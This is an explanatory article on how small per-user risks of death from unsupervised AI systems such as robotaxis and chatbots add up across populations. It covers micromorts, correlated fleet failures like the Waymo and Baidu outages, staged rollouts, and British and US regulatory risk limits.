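# Acceptable risk of death from unsupervised AI systems, and how a small risk per user adds up across a population

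## What a risk of death is measured against

The acceptable risk of death from a machine is the highest chance of killing someone at which a regulator, a firm or the public will still let the machine run. Engineers and officials have long set such limits for aircraft, chemical plants, medicines and nuclear reactors. AI has raised the question again because some systems now drive cars, answer medical questions and operate other software with nobody checking each action, and because a single system may serve millions of people.

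The number of users makes the decision hard. A person who learns that a product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing them this year will probably not worry. But the same risk across 60 million users means about 60 deaths that year. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, put the chance of death on fairground rides at 1 in 834 million per ride. Hardly anyone would avoid a carousel because of that risk, but HSE also assumed about a billion rides a year, which implies a little over one death annually.

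### With and without a human monitor

An unsupervised system is one whose actions take effect without a human reviewing each one in time to stop it. If an engineer only reads the logs the next morning, the system is unsupervised, because its actions have already taken effect. A chatbot is also unsupervised, though it controls no machinery, because its replies normally reach the reader before any employee has seen them.

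Robotaxis (taxis that drive themselves) operate both with and without a human monitor. Tesla opened its service in Austin, Texas, with a monitor in the front seat, and seven months later, in January 2026, it began carrying riders without one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). At first only "a few" cars ran that way, Claims Journal (2026) reported under the same headline. A monitor who sees the car failing to slow for a cyclist may be able to stop it. Any death rate from monitored trips therefore measures the car and the monitor together and does not describe trips without a monitor.

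A company's death rate per mile depends on which miles it counts. Tesla had driven nearly 2 million miles without driver supervision by the end of September 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), while in the San Francisco Bay Area it kept a safety driver in every car because California's rules require one. A single rate calculated from both kinds of miles would not accurately describe either service.

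A car with an empty front seat may still be supervised. Cars that Tesla counted as unsupervised might have had a monitor following in a second vehicle, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". It makes no difference where that person sits. Driver assistance of the "hands off, eyes on" kind should fail this test, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*. The same section of the Act requires a self-driving vehicle to be capable of travelling "to an acceptably safe standard", but gives no number for that standard. The definitions had still not come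 into force a year after the Act passed, according to Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

Removing the human supervisor also removes work that nobody had written down. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the car industry's safety standards contain assumptions from when humans supervised the machines. Designers typically show that a machine is safe within certain conditions and rely on a person to keep it there, such as a pilot who declines to fly into extreme weather. Without that person, the system has to detect that it has left those conditions and respond safely. An unsupervised car can therefore kill people in ways that never occurred on supervised trips.

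### Units of exposure

A risk of "one in a million" is incomplete without a unit. HSE advises expressing risks that everyone faces all the time, such as lightning, as a chance per year, and other risks by how much of the activity people do, such as per journey or per kilometre.

In this invented example, riders of a driverless taxi service die at a rate of one for every 100 million miles. Each car carries one rider, the average trip is 5 miles at 20 miles an hour, and the average customer takes 200 trips a year. A micromort, in the last column below, is a one-in-a-million chance of death.

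| Unit of exposure | Miles in one unit | Chance of death | Micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mile | 1 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |
| One trip | 5 | 1 in 20 million | 0.05 |
| One hour | 20 | 1 in 5 million | 0.2 |
| One customer for one year | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

The figures differ by a factor of a thousand from top to bottom, and the cars are the same in every row. A company that wants to reassure people will quote the first row and its critics the last. The assumptions matter as well. Halve the speed and the hourly risk halves, although each mile is as deadly as before. The table also takes every mile to be equally dangerous. If most of the deaths happened at the kerb, as riders got in and out, the risk would really attach to the trip, and the rate per mile would understate the danger to anyone who makes many short ones. (A chatbot has no miles at all. One can count conversations,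 hours or user-years, and none of these is the obvious choice.)

Comparing risks in different units can reverse their order. HSE's tables put the risk of death from rock climbing at 1 in 320,000 per climb, and the risk of death on the roads at 1 in 16,800 per year for the average person in the United Kingdom. HSE assumed that a climber makes 20 climbs a year, so the climber's annual risk is 1 in 16,000, slightly higher than the risk on the roads, although climbing looks about nineteen times safer if the units are ignored. The total number of climbs is also an estimate, based on an assumed 45,000 climbers. If the true number were half as large, the risk per climb would double.

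Ronald Howard, an American engineer, suggested the micromort in the 1970s to turn tiny fractions into whole numbers that people could compare. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, compare one micromort to throwing 20 coins and dying if all of them land heads. They also calculate that people in England and Wales faced roughly one micromort per day from accidents, murder, suicide and other external causes in 2008, when these killed about 18,000 of the 54 million people there. A general anaesthetic carries a risk of about 10 micromorts. A year of riding in the invented taxis therefore carries the same risk as one anaesthetic, or as ten days of the ordinary risk from external causes.

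Such comparisons leave out the benefits a person gets from taking the risk. They also work best for sudden deaths. Spiegelhalter and Pearson compare a micromort to a ticket in a lottery that nobody wants to win. Someone who survives a dive or a motorcycle ride can throw the ticket away, but a smoker has to keep every ticket and keeps adding more. The micromort would therefore be a poor unit for a product that did its damage slowly, over months of use.

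### One person, a population, and many deaths at once

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies from the system in a year. For the average taxi customer it is 10 micromorts, and this doesn't change as more customers sign up. Expected deaths are the number of people exposed multiplied by their average individual risk, so they rise with every new customer. With 10 million customers, the service kills about 100 riders a year.

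In *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria*, the process-safety consultant Baybutt (2012) works through the same effect for factories. A small firm with one plant and ten workers, each with a 1-in-1,000 risk of death a year, can expect one death in a century. A large firm with a hundred such plants can expect one every year, although its workers are in no more danger than the small firm's. Baybutt adds that a company whose plant ran at twice the permitted total risk could in theory comply by splitting it into two plants, without making anyone safer. A ceiling on total deaths is therefore of little use without a rule for what counts as one system, and any such rule will be hard to apply to software that a firm sells under several names or replaces with a new version every few months.

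HSE uses "societal risk" only for the risk of multiple deaths in a single event, not for the total toll on society. Analysts express it as the frequency of events that kill at least a given number of people. The invented service might kill 100 riders in separate crashes over the year, or all of them in one afternoon after a faulty software update. Expected deaths are 100 either way. Baybutt observes that people usually find ten deaths in one accident less tolerable than ten accidents with one death each, and that an average does not show this difference.

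If a system used across a whole country kills people one at a time, in different towns, its expected deaths may be very large while its societal risk, in the technical sense, is close to zero. Baybutt prefers the term "group risk" because the quantity does not relate to society at large. HSE also has a broader category, "societal concerns", which covers widespread harm as well as single disasters and could include scattered deaths on a large scale. A claim that a system has low societal risk is therefore unclear unless the writer says which of these they mean.

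### Whose deaths, and compared with what

The figures so far cover only riders. Suppose the taxis also kill 50 pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside the car each year, bringing the gross toll, or all the deaths the system causes, to 150. The net toll is the gross toll minus the deaths the system prevents. The 10 million customers travel a total of 10 billion miles a year. If human drivers would have killed 250 people over those miles, the service saves 100 lives on balance. Suppose instead that half of the miles replaced train journeys and that, for simplicity, the trains kill nobody. Human drivers would then have killed only 125 people, so the service adds 25 deaths even though the cars drive exactly as well as before.

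Koopman and Widen raise this possibility for real robotaxis. These could draw passengers away from mass transit, which is far safer than any car, and weaken its funding. Any net figure depends on a guess about what people would otherwise have done. It also needs a fair baseline for human driving, which Koopman and Widen consider hard to establish.

Gross deaths are easier to count, but a count can still miss some. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis getting in their way, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Koopman and Widen note that none of these incidents had definitively harmed anyone. But if a patient had died while a stalled robotaxi held up an ambulance, a tally of crashes would have missed the death.

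A net figure also does not show who dies. The people the service saves are mostly different from the 50 it kills outside its cars, who had not chosen to use it. HSE found that people are generally far less tolerant of risks that others impose on them, and over which they have little control, than of risks they choose to take, unless they think the risk negligible. Bystanders' risk also needs a different unit, because risk per trip does not apply to someone who takes no trips. In a country of 50 million, 50 such deaths a year equal one micromort per inhabitant per year, a tenth of the average customer's risk.

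Even that figure may not match anyone's actual risk. If half of the 50 deaths were among the 500,000 people who work in the street, such as road crews, traffic police and refuse collectors, each of them would face 50 micromorts a year from the taxis, five times the average customer's risk. Everyone else would face about half a micromort. Real exposure is also uneven. Of the 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 occurred around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district, though Koopman and Widen acknowledge that it is also among the busiest places in the country for emergency calls.

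HSE assesses risk for hypothetical people, including the person most exposed. For a nuclear plant, the analyst may imagine a child who never leaves the nearest house, someone who eats as much of the worst-affected local food as is plausible, and someone who stands at the point of highest dose throughout an accidental release. Otherwise, an employer could lower each worker's individual risk by dismissing people and hiring replacements, so that nobody spent long near the hazard, without reducing the number of workers who die each year.

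Exposure depends on more than time spent near the hazard. According to Baybutt, an ideal measure of individual risk would also account for how susceptible each person is to harm. This matters a good deal for a system that works through conversation. A healthy person and a suicidal person may spend the same number of hours with a chatbot, and counting only hours would treat their exposure as equal. HSE constructs as many hypothetical people as it needs to represent the exposed groups, then checks whether the real people fit. If they don't, the controls may have to be stricter.

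## From one person's risk to a population's deaths

The number of people a system kills in a year depends on how many people use it, N, and on the average chance that it kills a user that year, p. Part of the calculation assumes that users' deaths are independent of each other, which is often untrue for software.

### Expected deaths and the chance of at least one

Score each user 1 for a death and 0 for survival. A user with risk p scores p on average, so for N users:

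expected deaths = N × p

Averages add up in this way whether or not the deaths are connected. If users face different risks, p is their mean.

The chance that anyone dies at all takes one more step. Each user survives the year with probability 1 − p. If the deaths are independent, meaning that one death makes another neither more nor less likely, all N users survive with probability (1 − p)^N. Subtracting this from 1 gives:

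chance of at least one death = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

Here e is about 2.718. The shorter form works because 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p) when p is small. For 1,000 users who each face a risk of 1 in 10,000, both forms give about 9.5%, differing by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

Each cell below gives the expected deaths in a year, followed by the chance of at least one.

| Annual risk per user | 1,000 users | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
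|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 (9.5%) | 100 (>99.9%) | 1,000 (>99.9%) | 10,000 (>99.9%) | 100,000 (>99.9%) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 (1%) | 10 (>99.9%) | 100 (>99.9%) | 1,000 (>99.9%) | 10,000 (>99.9%) |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001 (0.1%) | 1 (63%) | 10 (>99.9%) | 100 (>99.9%) | 1,000 (>99.9%) |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 (0.01%) | 0.1 (9.5%) | 1 (63%) | 10 (>99.9%) | 100 (>99.9%) |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00001 (0.001%) | 0.01 (1%) | 0.1 (9.5%) | 1 (63%) | 10 (>99.9%) |
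| 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 (0.0001%) | 0.001 (0.1%) | 0.01 (1%) | 0.1 (9.5%) | 1 (63%) |

Expected deaths depend only on Np, so the same entries recur diagonally. A firm that makes its product ten times safer and then attracts ten times as many customers causes as many deaths as before. Small trials are also a poor guide to large releases. If a product carries a one-in-a-million annual risk of death for each user, a year-long trial with 1,000 people has a 99.9% chance of ending without a death, but the product would kill about 1,000 people a year if a billion used it.

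The number of deaths in a year can differ from the expected number, Np. When Np is 1 and the deaths are independent, there is a 37% chance of no deaths, a 37% chance of exactly one, an 18% chance of two and an 8% chance of three or more. HSE's figures for fairground rides correspond to about 1.2 expected deaths a year, which gives about a 70% chance of at least one death in a given year.

Larger totals vary less in proportion to their size. If deaths from a service are independent and average 100 a year, the actual number will fall between 80 and 120 in roughly 19 years out of 20, which is predictable enough that an insurer could set a premium.

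The formula can also be used to work out what risk per user would meet a given target. Suppose a regulator wanted a 95% chance that a system with 100 million users would kill nobody in a year. Np would have to be about 0.05, so each user's annual risk could be no more than about 1 in 2 billion. Hardly any users would ask for that much safety for themselves, and no firm could easily prove it had achieved it.

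### Accumulation over years and across products

Risk also adds up for one person over time. Someone who faces a risk p every year for T years has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^T of dying from it in that period, which is close to T × p when T × p is small. The average customer of the invented taxi service in the previous section faces 10 micromorts a year. Over 50 years, that adds up to about 500 micromorts, or a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying.

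Multiplying a yearly risk by the number of years overstates the total when the risk is large, because a person can die only once. A risk of 1 in 100 a year comes to 63% over a century, although multiplying gives 100%. The workers in Baybutt's factory example, with a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, would each have a 3.9% chance of being killed at work over a 40-year career, or about 1 in 25.

These calculations assume that the yearly risk stays the same. It may change if the firm replaces the software every month, the user grows frail, or the harm builds up with use. The chance of surviving the whole period is then the product of the chances of surviving each year.

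Risk accumulates in the same way across products. If a person uses 100 unsupervised systems, such as a car, a heating controller and a medical adviser, and each carries a risk of one micromort a year, the total is 100 micromorts a year. That is roughly the ordinary risk of death from external causes over 100 days. Over 70 years, the person would have about a 1-in-143 chance of dying from one of the systems.

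A regulator who approves the products one at a time would never see that figure. In a country of 50 million people who all use the same hundred products, each firm could truthfully report about 50 deaths a year, and the total would be 5,000.

The combined risk from several products is at most the sum of their separate risks, provided that no product makes another more dangerous. But products do interact. For example, a pill reminder may be safe until the home assistant that announces it crashes, and testing either product alone would not reveal the danger.

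### Unequal risk within a population

These totals don't depend on how the risk is spread among users. A product with 10 million users and an average risk of one micromort a year kills about 10 people a year, even if most users face a tenth of a micromort and a small group bears the rest. The table shows how much risk falls on that group as it gets smaller.

| Share of users at high risk | People at high risk | Annual risk for each of them | Annual risk for everyone else | Expected deaths, high-risk + others |
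|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 million | 9.1 micromorts (1 in 110,000) | 0.1 micromort | 9.1 + 0.9 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 90 micromorts (1 in 11,000) | 0.1 micromort | 9.0 + 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 900 micromorts (1 in 1,100) | 0.1 micromort | 9.0 + 1.0 |

The average is one micromort in every row, but in the last row 10,000 people face a risk 9,000 times greater than everyone else's, close to the risk faced by the workers in Baybutt's factory. If h is the risk in a high-risk group that makes up a share f of the users, and l is the risk to the others, then the mean is fh + (1 − f)l. Infinitely many combinations of h, l and f produce the same mean, so nobody can work out from the average alone how large the high-risk group is or how much risk it faces.

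The average risk can also fall without anyone becoming safer. If another 10 million low-risk people sign up for this product, the average falls from 1 micromort to 0.55, while deaths rise from 10 a year to 11.

Who bears the risk may matter as much as how many people die. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight and that road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. He stresses that he doesn't expect this to happen, but uses it to argue that the public would reject a technology with such a "risk hot spot", his term for a pattern of incidents with a common characteristic, however many lives it saved overall. Koopman offers no survey to support this prediction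 about public opinion, but total deaths can fall by three quarters while the risk to one group rises steeply. He proposes a separate limit that would bar an automated car from substantially increasing the risk to any identifiable group of road users.

### When deaths share a cause

So far we have assumed that one user's death doesn't change another user's chance of dying. That assumption is wrong for correlated failures, in which many copies of a system fail together from a shared cause. Each of the three products below has a million users, and each user faces a one-in-a-million risk of death.

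| | Independent deaths | Hidden flaw | Total failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the deaths arise | Each user faces a separate risk of 1 in a million | There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the product has a flaw, which would kill 1 user in 1,000 | There is a 1-in-a-million chance of a fault that would kill every user |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one death | 63% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
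| Likely toll if anyone dies | 1 or 2 | About 1,000 | 1 million |
| If one user dies of it, the chance that another particular user does | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | Certain |

A user who cares only about their own survival has no reason to prefer one of these products to another. A government does, because 1,000 deaths may overwhelm hospitals and destroy trust in a way that one death will not. Regulators show such differences with F-N curves, which plot how often events kill N or more people. But a hidden flaw might also kill 1,000 people one at a time, in different towns, over several months. A register of accidents might then list 1,000 separate events, although they all had one cause.

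Very little correlation is enough to produce this. Let ρ be the correlation between the fates of two users, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when both always die together. The variance of the death toll, a standard measure of its spread, is then:

variance = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For the hidden flaw, ρ is only about 0.001, and someone comparing users in pairs would probably never notice it. But N − 1 is nearly a million, so the variance is about 1,000 times as large as it would be if the deaths were independent.

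The product that may have a hidden flaw will usually have the better record, because it has a 99.9% chance of getting through its first year without a death, compared with 37% for the product with independent deaths. A clean first year is good evidence that the flaw is absent if the flaw would have appeared by then. It is not evidence about a flaw that appears only in a flood or a power cut, or about the next version of the software. Koopman makes a similar point about automated cars, whose good statistical record may not continue if an update introduces a serious safety problem.

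Frequent updates increase the risk. Suppose each release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of introducing a new flaw. A firm that issues 50 releases a year then has about a 5% chance of introducing at least one such flaw in a year, and about a 39% chance over ten years.

### Why copies of one system fail together

Copies of a program have the same blind spots, as the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner showed, so copies that face the same situation will tend to make the same mistake. In contrast, a human driver who misjudges a bend does not cause other drivers to misjudge it. Fog or ice can endanger many drivers at once, but they differ in skill and caution, and some stay at home.

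On 5 November 2026, three driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove into a freeway construction zone in California. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the state then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. Similar incidents had occurred in May. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. The company also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's ban did not apply, presumably because its cars drive much the same everywhere.

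One robotaxi's mistake can justify recalling thousands because they run copies of the same program, whereas one human driver's mistake in a flood wouldn't be a reason to correct thousands of other drivers. After one Waymo drove into a flooded road in San Antonio in May 2026, the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and issued a software update, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Another Waymo later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco and at least five Waymos stopped in the water, the city's mayor said in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July because they failed to identify smoke, after one of them had driven into an active emergency,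 according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

Software updates can fix every copy at once, which is an advantage over retraining human drivers. But if a firm replaces the software in a million devices overnight, a flaw in the new version reaches all of its users before anyone has seen what the flaw does.

A failure in shared infrastructure can disrupt a whole fleet even when the software in each car works as designed. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that requests for confirmation spiked. A backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

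Just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area and stopped 1,593 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco's coverage of a later City Hall hearing. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the software in the cars did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Requesting help and waiting is a cautious response for one car, but hundreds of cars doing it at once block the streets, and no test of a single car would have revealed this problem.

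Waymo acknowledged at the hearing that the same surge of requests slowed its telephone hotline for police and firefighters. City staff called the hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. If the remote assistants and the hotline each failed once in 1,000 emergencies, and one surge could disable both, they might fail together in close to 1 in 1,000 emergencies. An analyst who multiplied the two figures, as if the failures were independent, would expect both to fail together only once in a million. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published attempts to quantify the risks of advanced AI tend to overlook such dependencies between events.

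At least 100 robotaxis also stopped in the road in Wuhan, in central China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, a traffic officer said in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. They were run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and their passengers were afraid to get out because vehicles were passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Local media reported passengers being stuck for nearly two hours. Police said that nobody was injured, though Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) mentions some collisions.

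The cause remains uncertain. Police called it a "system malfunction". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication failure more likely than separate faults in many cars, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and followed a built-in rule to stop where they were, and that several vehicles behind could not avoid hitting them. This account fits the facts, but FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not disclosed a specific cause when the service returned to some outer districts in August.

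Even the share of the fleet that stopped is unclear. The Los Angeles Times put Baidu's Wuhan fleet at hundreds of cars, while Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* put it at more than 1,000. The stoppage could therefore have affected a tenth of the cars or several times that. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that China responded by suspending new licences for driverless cars and halting expansion at Baidu's competitors as well.

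Neither stoppage is known to have killed anyone. They show that hundreds of automated cars can fail at once, but not that such a failure could kill hundreds of people. The San Francisco stoppage was still dangerous. At least three Waymos got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

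Harm of this kind can grow faster than the number of stalled cars. An ambulance can drive around one robotaxi, but it may have no way through if robotaxis block every route to the hospital. In a disaster, more people would also need ambulances just when the cars stop. After the blackout, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could obstruct rescuers and put lives at risk in an earthquake, flood or fire. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

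### Staged rollout

A firm can limit the damage from a hidden flaw by releasing each version to a few users first. Suppose a new version has a flaw that would kill 1 user in 1,000 within a month. Releasing it to a million people at once would kill about 1,000 of them. If the firm first gave it to 10,000 people for a month, about 10 would die, and the chance that nobody died and the flaw went unnoticed would be about 1 in 22,000. After seeing the deaths, the firm would withdraw the version, sparing roughly 990 people.

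A staged rollout lowers both the expected deaths and the worst case, unlike most of the measures in this section. If the chance of such a flaw is 1 in 1,000, a staged rollout reduces expected deaths per release from 1 to about 0.01.

Milder flaws can get through the first stage undetected. If n people are in that stage and the flaw kills each of them with probability r during it, the chance of seeing no deaths is about e^(−nr). For a flaw that kills 1 user in 100,000 within a month, a month-long stage of 10,000 people has a 90% chance of passing without a death. The firm would then release the version to everyone, and about 10 people would die. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one death, the firm would need a first stage large enough that the expected number of deaths is about three.

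Near misses can give an earlier warning. If the milder flaw caused 100 near misses for every death, the 10,000-person stage would produce about 10 near misses and probably no deaths. But the firm would have to record the near misses and recognise that the flaw could kill. This is easier when a car brakes late than when a user follows a chatbot's bad advice at home.

Some failures appear only at full scale. Waymo said its practice of asking for confirmation dated from its early deployment and had worked during smaller outages. A trial with eight cars in a blackout would have gone well, because 70 assistants could easily have answered them. A small first stage also won't reveal flaws that take effect only after it ends, or only in rare conditions that don't occur during it.

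Caution can also lead to deaths when the new version is safer. If the old version kills 10 of its million users a month and an update would prevent this, holding the update at 1% of users for a month means that about 10 of the others die. The firm must weigh the flaw it knows about against flaws the update may introduce, possibly before it has much evidence on either.

### Diverse versions

Another way to limit the harm from a shared flaw is to have people use different software. The million users could be divided among ten versions written by separate teams, each with its own 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw that kills 1 user in 1,000. The chance that at least one version is flawed rises to about 1%, but a flawed version now kills about 100 people. Disasters become ten times as frequent and a tenth as large, so expected deaths are still 1. Expected deaths may go up if each team has less money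 for testing than a single team would have had.

The calculation also assumes that the teams' mistakes are unrelated. If half of each version's risk comes from a component that all ten use, such as a map, a sensor or an AI model from the same supplier, the chance of a flaw that kills 1,000 people falls only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. A list of competing brands is therefore a poor guide to how diverse their products are. Different brands also face the same outside events, such as a power cut that turns off the traffic lights.

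China's regulators have drafted a mandatory national standard that addresses the shared dependency. According to 凤凰网科技, the standard, which was awaiting approval in mid-2026, would require a car that loses its connection or remote assistance to handle the situation with its own on-board system. If a lost connection caused the stoppage in Wuhan, cars that met this standard might not all have stopped in the road. But they would still run the same on-board program, so a mistake in how it responds to a lost connection would affect all of them at once.

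## Official limits for one person and for many people at once

Most official limits on the risk of death cap the yearly chance of death for one person, such as a worker or someone living near the hazard. The cap stays the same whether ten people face the risk or ten million. Other rules take the number of people into account, but regulators wrote most of them for explosions, reactor accidents and rocket launches, where many people could die at once.

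### Three regions of risk

British regulators began publishing such limits in response to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE state what level of risk it considered tolerable, so that Parliament and the public could discuss it. HSE published its answer in 1988 and a revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, in 1992. It defines an acceptable risk as one that people will take more or less as it is, and a tolerable risk as one they will live with in return for some benefit, provided that somebody controls it and reduces it further where possible.

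In 2001 HSE set out the scheme for hazards of all kinds, with three regions.

| Region | Yearly chance of death for one person | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must become safer or stop, except in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1 million | The operator must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
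| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Regulators do not usually ask for more |

HSE set the limit for workers at the highest risk it judged any substantial group ordinarily accepted, about 1 in 1,000 a year. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. HSE thought the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter, and noted that 1 in 10,000 matched the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home, a risk that does not lead people to change their behaviour. All three figures are therefore based on what people in Britain tolerated around 1990, not on a calculation of total deaths.

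Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because a new station could meet it. Most industries are well below the upper limits. HSE put the yearly risk of death in 1999/2000 at about 1 in 21,000 for British construction workers and 1 in 389,000 for people in service jobs.

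Risks in the tolerable region must be kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means a firm must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for the regulator's inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. At that value, a measure that prevents one death every ten years is worth £165,000 a year. The guidance assumed that a firm should spend at least the value of the benefit, and it mentioned a suggested ceiling of ten times that value for risks close to the upper limit.

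### A share of the background risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead set its 1986 safety goals relative to other risks. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of prompt death from other accidents that Americans generally face. Running the plant should also add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. These goals were a policy statement, not a regulation, but they influenced when the NRC required changes at existing plants.

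If other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the accident goal is 0.1% of that, or 1 in 2 million. HSE's 1992 figure for the average cancer risk in Britain was 1 in 300 a year, which makes the cancer goal 1 in 300,000. The two goals can therefore differ by a factor of several even though both use the same percentage.

A limit tied to background risk has to change when the background does. In *Acceptable risk from ammunition storage*, Holm (2026) explains how this works for workers at ammunition stores. Their current limit of 4 deaths per 100,000 workers a year is based on the rate of fatal work accidents in 1990–1991, which was 4.3 per 100,000. By 2019–2023 that rate had fallen to 1.3, so the new criterion is 1 per 100,000. HSE's limits are fixed and don't adjust in this way. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues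 (2018) write that British industry still widely uses the 2001 figures.

The percentage also applies to one source of risk at a time. A thousand technologies that each added 0.1% to the risk of accidental death would together double it.

### Local limits applied to a whole country

The table applies these limits to 10,000 people living near a plant and to a country of 340 million, roughly the population of the United States. In each case everyone faces exactly the permitted risk.

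| Limit | Yearly chance of death | Expected deaths, 10,000 neighbours | Expected deaths, 340 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 34,000 |
| US nuclear goal for accidents, if other accidents kill 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million | 0.005 | 170 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 340 |

The upper limit is too high at this scale. HSE proposed it for the public around a single large plant, where few people live close enough to face a risk near the maximum. If it applied to every resident of the United States, it would allow one product to kill nearly as many people as die on the country's roads.

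An annual risk of one in a million means one death a century around the plant, and a regulator could understandably give priority to other risks. Across the country, the same risk means almost one death a day from a single product. HSE acknowledged in 2001 that a low average risk to each individual may still add up to a total that society will not accept. Its example was the use of gas, which killed about 1 person in 1.51 million in Great Britain each year between 1994 and 1999. That risk was within the broadly acceptable region, but in a population of some 57 million it meant about 38 deaths a year. HSE nevertheless ran publicity campaigns and pursued landlords who skipped safety checks on heating systems, because the deaths caused public concern and fell partly on tenants who had little control over the appliances.

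A risk of one in a million can still help a person decide whether to use a product, but a regulator cannot tell from that figure alone whether a national product is safe enough. A defect that was hardly worth investigating at one plant may kill hundreds of people when it occurs in a product used across the country.

### Tightening the rules as separate deaths add up

A regulator might want a stricter limit for a larger population because more people will die in separate incidents, or because a single incident might kill many people. These concerns need different rules. A limit on total expected deaths addresses the first, but it counts deaths the same way whether they happen separately or together.

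The ALARP test already takes account of deaths that happen separately, since the benefit of a safety measure depends on how many people it protects. Suppose a measure lowers each person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 10 million. Among 10,000 neighbours of a plant, it would prevent one death in a thousand years, which is worth £1,650 a year at £1.65 million per death. Among 340 million users of a product, it would prevent 34 deaths a year, worth about £56 million. A software fix that cost £5 million a year would therefore be well worth the money for the product but far too expensive for the plant.

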